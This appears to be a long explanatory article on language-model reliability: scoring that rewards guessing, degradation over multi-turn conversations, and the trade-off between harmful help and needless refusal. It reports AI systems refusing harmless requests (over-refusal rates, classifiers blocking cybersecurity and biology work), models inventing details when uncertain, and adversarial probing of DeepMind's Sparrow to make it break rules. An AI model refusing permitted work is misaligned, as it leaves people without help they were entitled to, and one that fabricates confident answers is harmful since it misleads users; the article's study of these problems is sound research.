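| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 15.9 | −66.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 24.7 | −37.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | −0.4 | −33.2 |

o3 beats GPT-5 on plain accuracy. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, GPT-5 is well ahead, because it declined some of the questions it would have got wrong. With a penalty of 3, GPT-5 mini overtakes GPT-5, despite answering only 16% of the questions correctly. The models were not told about a penalty and might have behaved differently if they had been.

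### Would better scoring be enough?

The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on such a test, but not that these tests cause real models to guess. They would do so only if developers trained or selected models for benchmark scores strongly enough to shape this behaviour, and the evidence for that is mixed. GPT-5 declined to answer more often than o3, with slightly lower accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the FACTS questions, so companies do release models that lose points by declining to answer.

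But models have not become steadily more cautious. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported by the blog Live in the Future, it had the highest accuracy yet on one knowledge test, at 57%, but hallucinated on nearly nine in ten of the questions it could not answer correctly. This is what we would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, though one model's results cannot show the cause.

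Benchmarks may be only part of the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which can teach an agent to invent details if they give higher scores to long, confident replies. Changing leaderboard scoring would not correct a reward model that had learned raters' preference for confident replies.

A penalty also works only if the model can judge its own chance of being right. The questions about paintings and papers suggest that models have some of this ability, but it is weakest where they know a little. A model that is 90% confident but right only half the time will keep answering under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of one point per question.

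Most replies are also harder to score than an answer giving someone's birthday. An agent writing a biography can leave out a doubtful date, give only the decade, or ask which John Smith the user means, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" do not cover these options. The proper penalty for a wrong answer depends on the user. Someone playing a pub quiz may want any answer with at least a 20% chance of being right, which corresponds to a penalty of a quarter of a point. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine may want 99%, which corresponds to 99 points.

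## Keeping track of a conversation over many turns

HalluHard's conversations last only three turns. Real ones can run much longer, and a good reply may depend on a remark the user made near the start. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for ten easy flowers for the home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so an agent that overlooks the earlier remark may give fluent but dangerous advice.

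### How earlier turns reach the model

Because a model carries nothing over between turns, most chat systems resend the whole conversation each time. This loses nothing, but the text keeps growing. If each exchange adds 400 tokens, the tenth request carries 3,600 tokens of history, and the ten requests together carry 18,000. The history also includes irrelevant turns, which can hurt performance. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one or two messages that were on topic but irrelevant to the task lowered performance by about 8%.

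The resent text also includes the model's own mistakes. Ye and colleagues report that leaving out the model's replies has mixed effects. Models that received only the user's messages were less likely to reuse outdated figures from their earlier replies, such as a price the user had since changed. But those replies helped models keep track of casual remarks, such as the one about the cat.

Cutting the oldest turns takes little compute, but with a limit like Meena's seven turns, the mention of the cat would be dropped long before the user asked about flowers. Sending only the latest message loses even more. In 45% to 50% of the real conversations in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, the user had specified something earlier, such as a budget, that the last message did not mention. In conversations with at least five user messages, the share was above 70%.

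Software can also have a model summarize the earlier turns. Singh and colleagues found that a model simply asked for a summary often left out the user's instructions. In their alternative, a model rewrites every four exchanges as one short exchange, guided by examples that show what to keep word for word. The rewriting happens in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait. In conversations of ten turns, this cut the history by up to 72%, with no statistically significant change in performance across ten datasets. A simple rule skips conversations that are too dense to condense safely. Without this rule, the score for captioning tables fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

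A memory system stores selected facts outside the conversation and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. These facts can remain available in later chats, but the agent can't use anything the system didn't store or fails to retrieve. For example, the system might save "owns a cat" but not retrieve it when the user asks about flowers, even though lilies are poisonous to cats.

### One instruction in several messages

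A model can also have the whole conversation in its context and still use it badly. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models the same task either all at once or a piece at a time. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

In one of the tasks, a school maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The house is now worth $200,000 and has cost him $130,000, so his profit is $70,000. In the split version, the user first says only that a friend sold his home, and asks about the profit. The price, the repair cost and the rise in value follow in separate messages, so a model that answers the first message with a figure has to invent all three.

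Laban and colleagues split 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks. In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing the piece that best fitted the agent's last reply. They ran 15 models ten times on each version of each instruction, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single prompt. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

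| Task | Full instruction | List of pieces | Split conversation | Split as a share of full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52% |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

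Across all 15 models, scores with the list were 95.1% of those with the full instruction. Rewording the instruction as separate pieces therefore explains little of the drop.

The paper's headline figure, a 39% drop, comes from the last column. On average over the six tasks, GPT-4.1 kept 62% of its score, and the 15 models together kept 61%. Averaging the scores themselves instead gives a fall from about 66 to 40, or 27 points. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which matches no average in the results. It is closer to a strong model's results on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, where GPT-4.1 fell from 94 to 63.

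### Less able or less reliable?

An average can fall because a model can no longer do a task, or because it now succeeds only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues calculated three numbers from the ten scores for each instruction:

- Average performance is the mean of the ten scores.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile, a score near the model's best.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between good runs and bad ones.

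Here are two sets of ten invented scores for the same instruction:

| Version | Ten scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instruction | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 15 |
| Split conversation | 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 | 60 | 90 | 70 |

In the split conversation, this model can still do the task well, but not reliably. The real results were similar, with aptitude falling by 15% (from 76 to 65) and unreliability rising by 112% (from 24 to 50) on average across the 15 models. Strong models were more reliable than weak ones when given the full instruction, but all of them were about equally unreliable in split conversations.

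When an answer can only be right or wrong, aptitude, the 90th percentile score, can be high even if a model often fails. A model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time. The small fall in aptitude therefore means only that the models could still sometimes solve most of these problems.

Making the models less random did not solve the problem. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the model was given the full instruction. In split conversations, unreliability fell only from 41 to 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. A tiny difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

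### What repetition restores

Laban and colleagues also tried reminding the model of what the user had said. In the recap version, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every piece again. In the repetition version, each message repeated all the earlier pieces. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
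| --- | --- | --- |
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split conversation with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Split conversation with repetition | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, but it depends on knowing which message will be the last, which isn't possible in real use. Repetition recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. A sentence in the system message warning that details might be missing raised GPT-4o's score by only one point.

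The list and the recap both put every requirement into one message. The main difference is that the recap comes after the model's own earlier replies. Scores were 14 to 18 points lower with the recap, which suggests that those replies cause much of the drop in scores.

Laban and colleagues identify four likely causes:

- Models answer too soon. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations where the first answer came in the opening fifth scored 30.9, compared with 64.4 where it came in the last fifth.
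- They build on their wrong answers. Later answers get longer, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the full instruction.
- They neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, but only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns.
- They write too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the longest replies scored lower than those with the shortest, perhaps because long replies contain more assumptions.

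These are correlations, and the evidence on early answers is the most doubtful. The comparison did not hold the instruction fixed, so models may have answered early more often on harder problems. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a detector that made them ask a question when details seemed to be missing. When the detector missed a gap and the model answered too soon, the conversation still ended correctly about as often as the others, within 4 percentage points, because the model revised its answer when the remaining details arrived.

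### How well does the finding hold up?

On 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 when the user gave the information in two messages instead of one, a split that may seem less artificial than eight pieces. The decline in performance disappeared when each message was a task in itself. GPT-4o translated a German document about as well two sentences at a time as all at once. Models evidently have trouble when a new message changes what the whole answer should be.

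Newer models do only slightly better. Laban's team repeated the test in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In the same month, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5% on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. (They print 92.7% for the first figure, but the four scores average 91%.)

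The size of the drop also depends on how researchers run the test. Singh and colleagues used some of the same split instructions, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 83% on maths and 77% on database queries when it received the full history. In Laban and colleagues' test, it scored 62% and 35%. The two studies chose different items and sometimes checked answers differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the differences are large enough that the 39% drop is better read as the result of one procedure than as a general property of conversations.

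Laban and colleagues believe their test understates the problem. Their simulated user is cooperative, eventually reveals every detail and never changes its mind. The scoring also favours the split version, because a model gets credit for its best answer at any turn, while a model with the full instruction gets one attempt.

Those are good reasons, but the simulated user also makes the test harder because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it rarely corrects a wrong assumption. If an agent calculated Josh's profit from an invented price, a real user would probably object, which would clearly signal the mistake to the agent. We therefore can't tell from these simulations whether real users see a larger or a smaller drop.

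### Do models misread what the user means?

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation. Training rewards models for being helpful, so when details are missing, a model guesses what a typical user would want. It then tends to treat the user's next message as approval of its guess when the user meant to correct it. To separate understanding a request from carrying it out, they write:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation), summed over the possible intents

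Suppose GPT-5.2 gets 91% of tasks right when it has understood them and none when it hasn't. A score of 48.5% then means that it understood the user about 53% of the time.

Their remedy is a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The agent receives this request instead of the conversation. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derived from examples of failed conversations. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%.

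Liu and colleagues also tested other ways of handling the history on GPT-4o-mini. The mediator raised the model's score from 53.6% to 73.9%, but a summary raised it only to 54.7%, and Mem0, a memory system that stores and retrieves facts, to 56.5%. Losing track of facts is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, since the model already had them in its context and did not apply them correctly.

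The mediator's success is weaker evidence about intent than it looks. One of its rules is to use only what the user said and ignore the agent's replies. Like the list of pieces, it therefore gathers the requirements into one message without the model's own guesses. Liu and colleagues also say the mediator adapts to how each user expresses themselves, but they tested it with only one kind of simulated user.

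They go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user means. This is true early in a conversation, but by the last turn the user's messages contain everything in the list of pieces, and models do well when given the list.

### Training a model to wait

A model that can solve a problem from the list can serve as its own teacher. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) applied this idea to five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

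They first used supervised fine-tuning on maths problems split into pieces. While details are missing, each example reply is a brief statement that more is needed or a question about a specific detail. The last reply is a correct answer that the same model generated when given all the pieces in a list. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split maths problems from 44.7% to 55.6%, but models trained this way tended to delay answering even when they had enough information.

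The next stage compares two versions of the model on the same final answer. The original model acts as the teacher and sees the list. The student is the version in training, and it sees the split conversation, including the replies it has just written. For each token of the answer, both models give probabilities for what comes next, and training brings the student's closer to the teacher's:

loss = average over the answer's tokens of ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

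Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, m is their average, and KL is the divergence that RLHF also uses to keep an agent close to its starting model. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.5, and both put the rest on the same wrong token. The loss for that token is 0.10, and it would be zero if they agreed. The student gets a signal at every token, whereas a single reward at the end of a conversation wouldn't show which part went wrong.

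These are the results on maths problems, in percent:

| Model | List, before training | Split, before training | Split, after training | Share of the list score reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

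Training the student on its own replies was important. When Chen and colleagues used ready-made replies instead, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 60%. Using a larger teacher did not make up for the lack of this training. When Llama 3.1 8B taught the 3-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, the smaller model's score fell from 39.2% to 30.7%.

The trained models also wrote up to a third less text, because they made short requests for details instead of long guesses. After training, the smallest model scored 7.6 points lower on the list version, while the others' scores changed by at most 4.4 points. The skill transferred to other tasks after a little more fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on at most 201 examples of database queries raised Phi-4's score on split database tasks from 38.5% to 82.2%.

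So training can close most of the gap, at least for small models and this kind of conversation. In both training and testing, the user supplies every necessary detail, one piece at a time. When the user gave false values and later corrected them in a small extra test, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before. The study did not systematically test users who change their goals or never mention an important detail.

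### Asking the right questions

Waiting helps only if the user volunteers the missing information. Otherwise the agent has to ask for it, which requires working out what to ask and when to stop. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

They measure how incomplete a problem is by a number k, the smallest number of missing facts that is certain to settle the answer. Suppose we know that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always settles the answer, so k is 3. An agent may need fewer questions in practice. If the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough.

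The models almost always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. On logic problems where k was 2, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. No model picked the right set of facts in more than 40% of problems when k was 2, or 20% when k was 3, and telling them k helped only modestly. They often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer.

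In the logic problems, a bad first question did little harm if the next one was useful. For 12 of the 14 models, the rate of gathering enough information was then within 5 percentage points of the rate after a good first question. Order mattered more in medicine. With pelvic pain, for example, the agent should establish whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they had collected every necessary fact.

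Huang and colleagues record whether the agent gathered enough information separately from whether its answer was right, because a model can guess correctly without enough information. On an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters got 60% to 70% of cases right from an incomplete description alone. A model can also ask good questions but fail to use the answers well. When several models received the same finished game of Twenty Questions, some named the hidden object much more often than others.

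Kamiński and colleagues found a similar gap between asking and using the answers. Their simulated user knew the missing details and could answer questions about them. The second row of the table shows an ideal case, where the software knew whether enough information had arrived and made the model ask a question whenever it hadn't:

| Share of conversations that ended correctly | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
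| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| A question whenever details were missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| A recap before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

Perfectly timed questions helped three of the models but not Qwen. When the software triggered questions at random, every model did worse than with no intervention. The recap improved all four models, and it beat the perfectly timed questions by a wide margin for Qwen and Granite. For models of this size, restating what the user has said seems a safer first step than prompting more questions.

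### When every message is complete

In many conversations, a user asks one complete question, then another on a related topic. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier turns in such conversations lower the quality of the next reply. The study took single requests from AlpacaEval and put up to seven related exchanges before each. A model answered each request with and without this history, and GPT-4.1 judged which reply was better. A win rate below 50% means the model did worse with the history.

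| Model | Win rate of its reply in conversation |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

GPT-5.2 lost almost half of its accuracy when Liu and colleagues spread a task over several messages, but here it did only slightly worse with earlier turns than without them. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that a few earlier turns do little harm to this model's performance when it doesn't have to combine them. Small deficits are also hard to interpret, because a reply that sensibly skips what the agent has already explained may seem less complete than one written from scratch.

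Olmo's low scores may reflect its training data, since open recipes contain little conversation. To make more, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded versions of a real request, then placed these before the original as earlier turns. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 such conversations, its win rate rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. But its score for following precise instructions fell from 81.3 to 76.7, and its score on a knowledge test fell from 66.7 to 61.4.

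Preference training avoided most of this decline. Adding 10,000 of the new conversations to Olmo's usual preference data raised the win rate from 35% to 41.2%, while the instruction-following score fell only from 82.6 to 81.5 and the knowledge score stayed about the same. Graf and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning depends more than preference training on the quality of the model that writes the replies, because the trained model copies them directly.

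### Dozens of turns

The hardest conversations are long ones in which the user keeps changing things. In July 2026, Ye and colleagues tested 22 configurations of recent models on 209 tasks in Chinese, each with 12 to 76 turns. In one task, a user revises a set of prices several times, then restores an old one and asks for the final list. In another, "it" refers to something from more than 20 turns earlier, although a more recent topic would also fit.

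OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. Its replies met 77.2% of the requirements, weighted by importance, but only 41.1% of the replies met all of them. The second figure matters more to someone who wants to use a reply without checking it, since one outdated price can spoil a quotation. The researchers chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so these numbers don't show how often everyday conversations go wrong.

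No model was best at everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at remembering casual remarks and working out what "it" meant, but often reported outdated values, partly because its own earlier replies repeated them. Grok 4.5 did well at tracking changes but poorly on casual remarks. In one conversation, it remembered the cat and left out the lilies, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats.

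Reasoning before answering raised the overall scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points. It helped least on tasks where the model should hold back. In one such task, a user in pharmaceutical quality control lists the formal signals that must appear before anyone quarantines a batch. Later the user reports only weaker signs, such as an unsigned draft, and asks for the quarantine plan anyway. A good reply notes what is still pending and does not write the plan. The best model scored 64.8% on these tasks and the worst 49.8%.

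## Making replies safe without making them useless

An agent that writes a quarantine plan before there is enough evidence is helping when it should hold back. Much of safety training aims to prevent the same mistake in higher-stakes cases, such as when someone wants help hurting another person. But an agent can also hold back too often. A parent who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix needs an answer, and refusing to give one could lead to an accident.

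Safety therefore involves two error rates:

harmful-help rate = harmful requests the agent helps with / all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests the agent refuses / all harmless requests

On a test with both harmful and harmless requests, an agent that refuses everything has a harmful-help rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. An agent that answers everything has the opposite scores. Each agent is perfect on one measure, so a developer who publishes only one rate has shown very little about whether an agent is both safe and useful.

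Because most requests are harmless, a low over-refusal rate can still affect many people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. An agent that helps with 5% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones gives 50 harmful replies and 9,990 needless refusals. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how bad the 50 replies are, which neither rate measures.

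### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind's Sparrow, from 2022, was an early attempt to limit both unsafe and unhelpful replies. Glaese and colleagues started with Chinchilla, a pre-trained model with 70 billion parameters, and a prompt that demonstrated good conversation. They divided their goals into 23 short rules that a rater could understand without context. One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening", and others prohibited financial advice and claims to have a body.

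In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In the other, called adversarial probing, each rater received a single rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and then judged whether it had. LaMDA's raters had also labelled breaches of separate rules, but Google combined the labels into one safety score.

To find out whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations. Participants targeted one specific rule in half of them and a general rule against harmful statements in the other half. Those given a specific rule were better at finding breaches of it, especially for financial advice, which the others seldom thought to try. Raters also agreed more about whether a conversation broke any specific rule (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than about whether it was harmful in general (0.37). The general rule still uncovered at least 19 conversations with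 harms that no specific rule covered.

The team trained a preference model on the raters' choices and a rule model to estimate the chance that a conversation broke each rule. At each turn Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four of them using search results, and software ranked them by:

score = [exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r̄))] × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and pᵢ is the estimated chance that the reply follows rule i. The first factor is 0.5 for an average reply and 0.73 for one that scores a point higher. The second factor averages over all the rules, so one likely breach lowers it only slightly. With 23 rules, a reply with a 10% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the rest gets a second factor of 0.90. If its preference score is a point above average, its total is 0.66, which is higher than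 the 0.5 for an average reply that follows every rule. A system with a safety threshold like LaMDA's would have discarded the rule-breaking reply.

Sparrow also learned from both models through reinforcement learning. Training on preferences alone made people like its replies more but led it to break more rules. Adding the rule model and provocative conversations to the training reduced rule-breaking. People who tried to make the final version break a specific rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

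The improvement was uneven: training did not reduce breaches of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. Web searches often returned convincing support for medical claims and even for stereotypes. To protect its raters, the team had collected less data on distressing subjects. And many of the people choosing between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have preferred replies that broke them.

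Raters who could see the web text Sparrow had used judged 78% of its replies with evidence to be plausible and supported by that text. Sparrow supplied evidence in 84% of the turns where raters thought a reply needed it. The researchers also checked 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true.

Rules about single replies cannot catch harms that appear only across many replies. An agent could follow the rule against stereotypes in each reply and still hardly ever mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns with questions whose answers can either reinforce or challenge a stereotype, scored from −1 (always challenges) to 1 (always reinforces). Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test about gender and occupations, and from 0.05 to 0.10 on BBQ questions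 that give too little information to answer. Much of the BBQ increase seems to have come from the trained model answering "I don't know" less often. Raters' preferences may have taught it to attempt an answer, and its guesses tended to match the stereotype.

### From refusal to partial help

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. This requires judging the user's intent, which is often unclear from the message. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Refusing to answer fails the student, but a fully detailed answer could help the attacker.

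*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which assesses the reply instead of the request. Fine-tuning examples teach the model to answer harmless requests in full. On restricted subjects, it learns to give general information without practical instructions. When even that would be unsafe, it learns to decline, give a brief reason and suggest alternatives.

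A model should withhold a reply that would make it materially easier to do harm. For example, it may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not a usable procedure. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse the overview too.

Reinforcement learning then uses a simple reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal. These invented scores show how the formula treats three replies to a request on a restricted subject:

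| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

If the reward were the sum of the two scores, the bare refusal would earn 1.1, more than two thirds of the best reply's 1.6. Multiplying the scores instead gives the refusal only a sixth of the best reply's reward, so training strongly pushes the model to offer something useful that is also safe.

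To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an older model trained to refuse. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Safe replies | Judged more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
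| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The two test models provide better evidence than GPT-5 and o3, which differ in much more than safety training. The test models were about equally safe, but one was much more helpful.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

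In tests with a model as grader, helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. On that scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety information gets at least one point more, so much of the gain may just reflect more informative refusals.

Some of these refusals are still better for the user than others. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale from a direct answer, through partial help and a plain refusal, to a reply that scolds the user or rejects even safe related requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering constructive alternatives.

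### How often do agents refuse harmless requests?

XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, contains harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures these refusals by searching replies for phrases like "I cannot", which misses refusals that are worded differently. A classifier built to detect harmful text wouldn't work for this, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful and would be labeled safe.

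*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, and counted a refusal only when two judges from different model families agreed. The older over-refusal sets were close to saturated, so they can hardly distinguish current models from one another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports both errors on tests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the table, Anthropic's "harmless response" rates are converted into harmful-help rates:

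| Model | Harmful help, no system message | Over-refusal, no system message | Harmful help, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

The system message on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, contains safety instructions. It made all four models give harmful help less often but refuse harmless requests more often. Fable 5.1 made both errors less often than Sonnet 5 on Claude.ai, so the error rates depend on more than the chosen level of caution.

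The rates of harmful help also reflect strict grading. Anthropic counted as harmful many replies that discouraged drug use but included practical details on reducing its dangers. A health worker might consider some of them good advice.

The over-refusal rates may look better than users' experience, because Anthropic measured them without the separate classifiers that block risky exchanges in its products. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites the outside testing firm Vals AI, which reported that nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it gave the previous version, Fable 5, were refused. A biologist could therefore find an agent unusable even though the model itself almost never refuses. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1, and has since released a successor, according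 to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Refusing harmless requests is a bigger problem for models that take speech as input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested such models on spoken requests that seem harmful but aren't. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of these requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Average refusal rates fell when the models also received a written description of the background, so part of the problem was their poor use of the context in the audio.

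### Long conversations and people in distress

Most of these tests use a single message. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training can degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

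To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A grader then checks the whole conversation against a rubric for the subject. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single risky messages, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the longer conversations. With Claude.ai's system message, it did so in 94%. The margins of error are large, at 14 percentage points for the 60% result and 7 for the 94% result.

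Part of the gap comes from scoring whole conversations rather than single replies. If a model has a 95% chance of replying well at each of ten turns, and the turns are independent, it replies well at all ten about 60% of the time. But Anthropic's reviewers also saw the model change its behaviour during conversations on other subjects. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

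OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to define good and bad replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how an October update changed GPT-5's scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each subject. Clinicians separately compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o:

| Subject | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version | Reduction in bad replies from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
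| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. The graders were language models that checked only whether a reply contained anything prohibited, so a reply could pass without comforting the user.

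The clinicians' judgements are closer to what matters, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Another qualified clinician would therefore have accepted some of the remaining "bad" replies.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among the 900 million weekly users it reported four months later, that would be about 1.35 million people. Because the rate is so low, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. A detector that catches 99% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 1,150 people in every 100,000, and only about 150 of them would show such signs. If the agent responded to everyone flagged as if they were suicidal, most of them would get a reply that didn't fit their situation.

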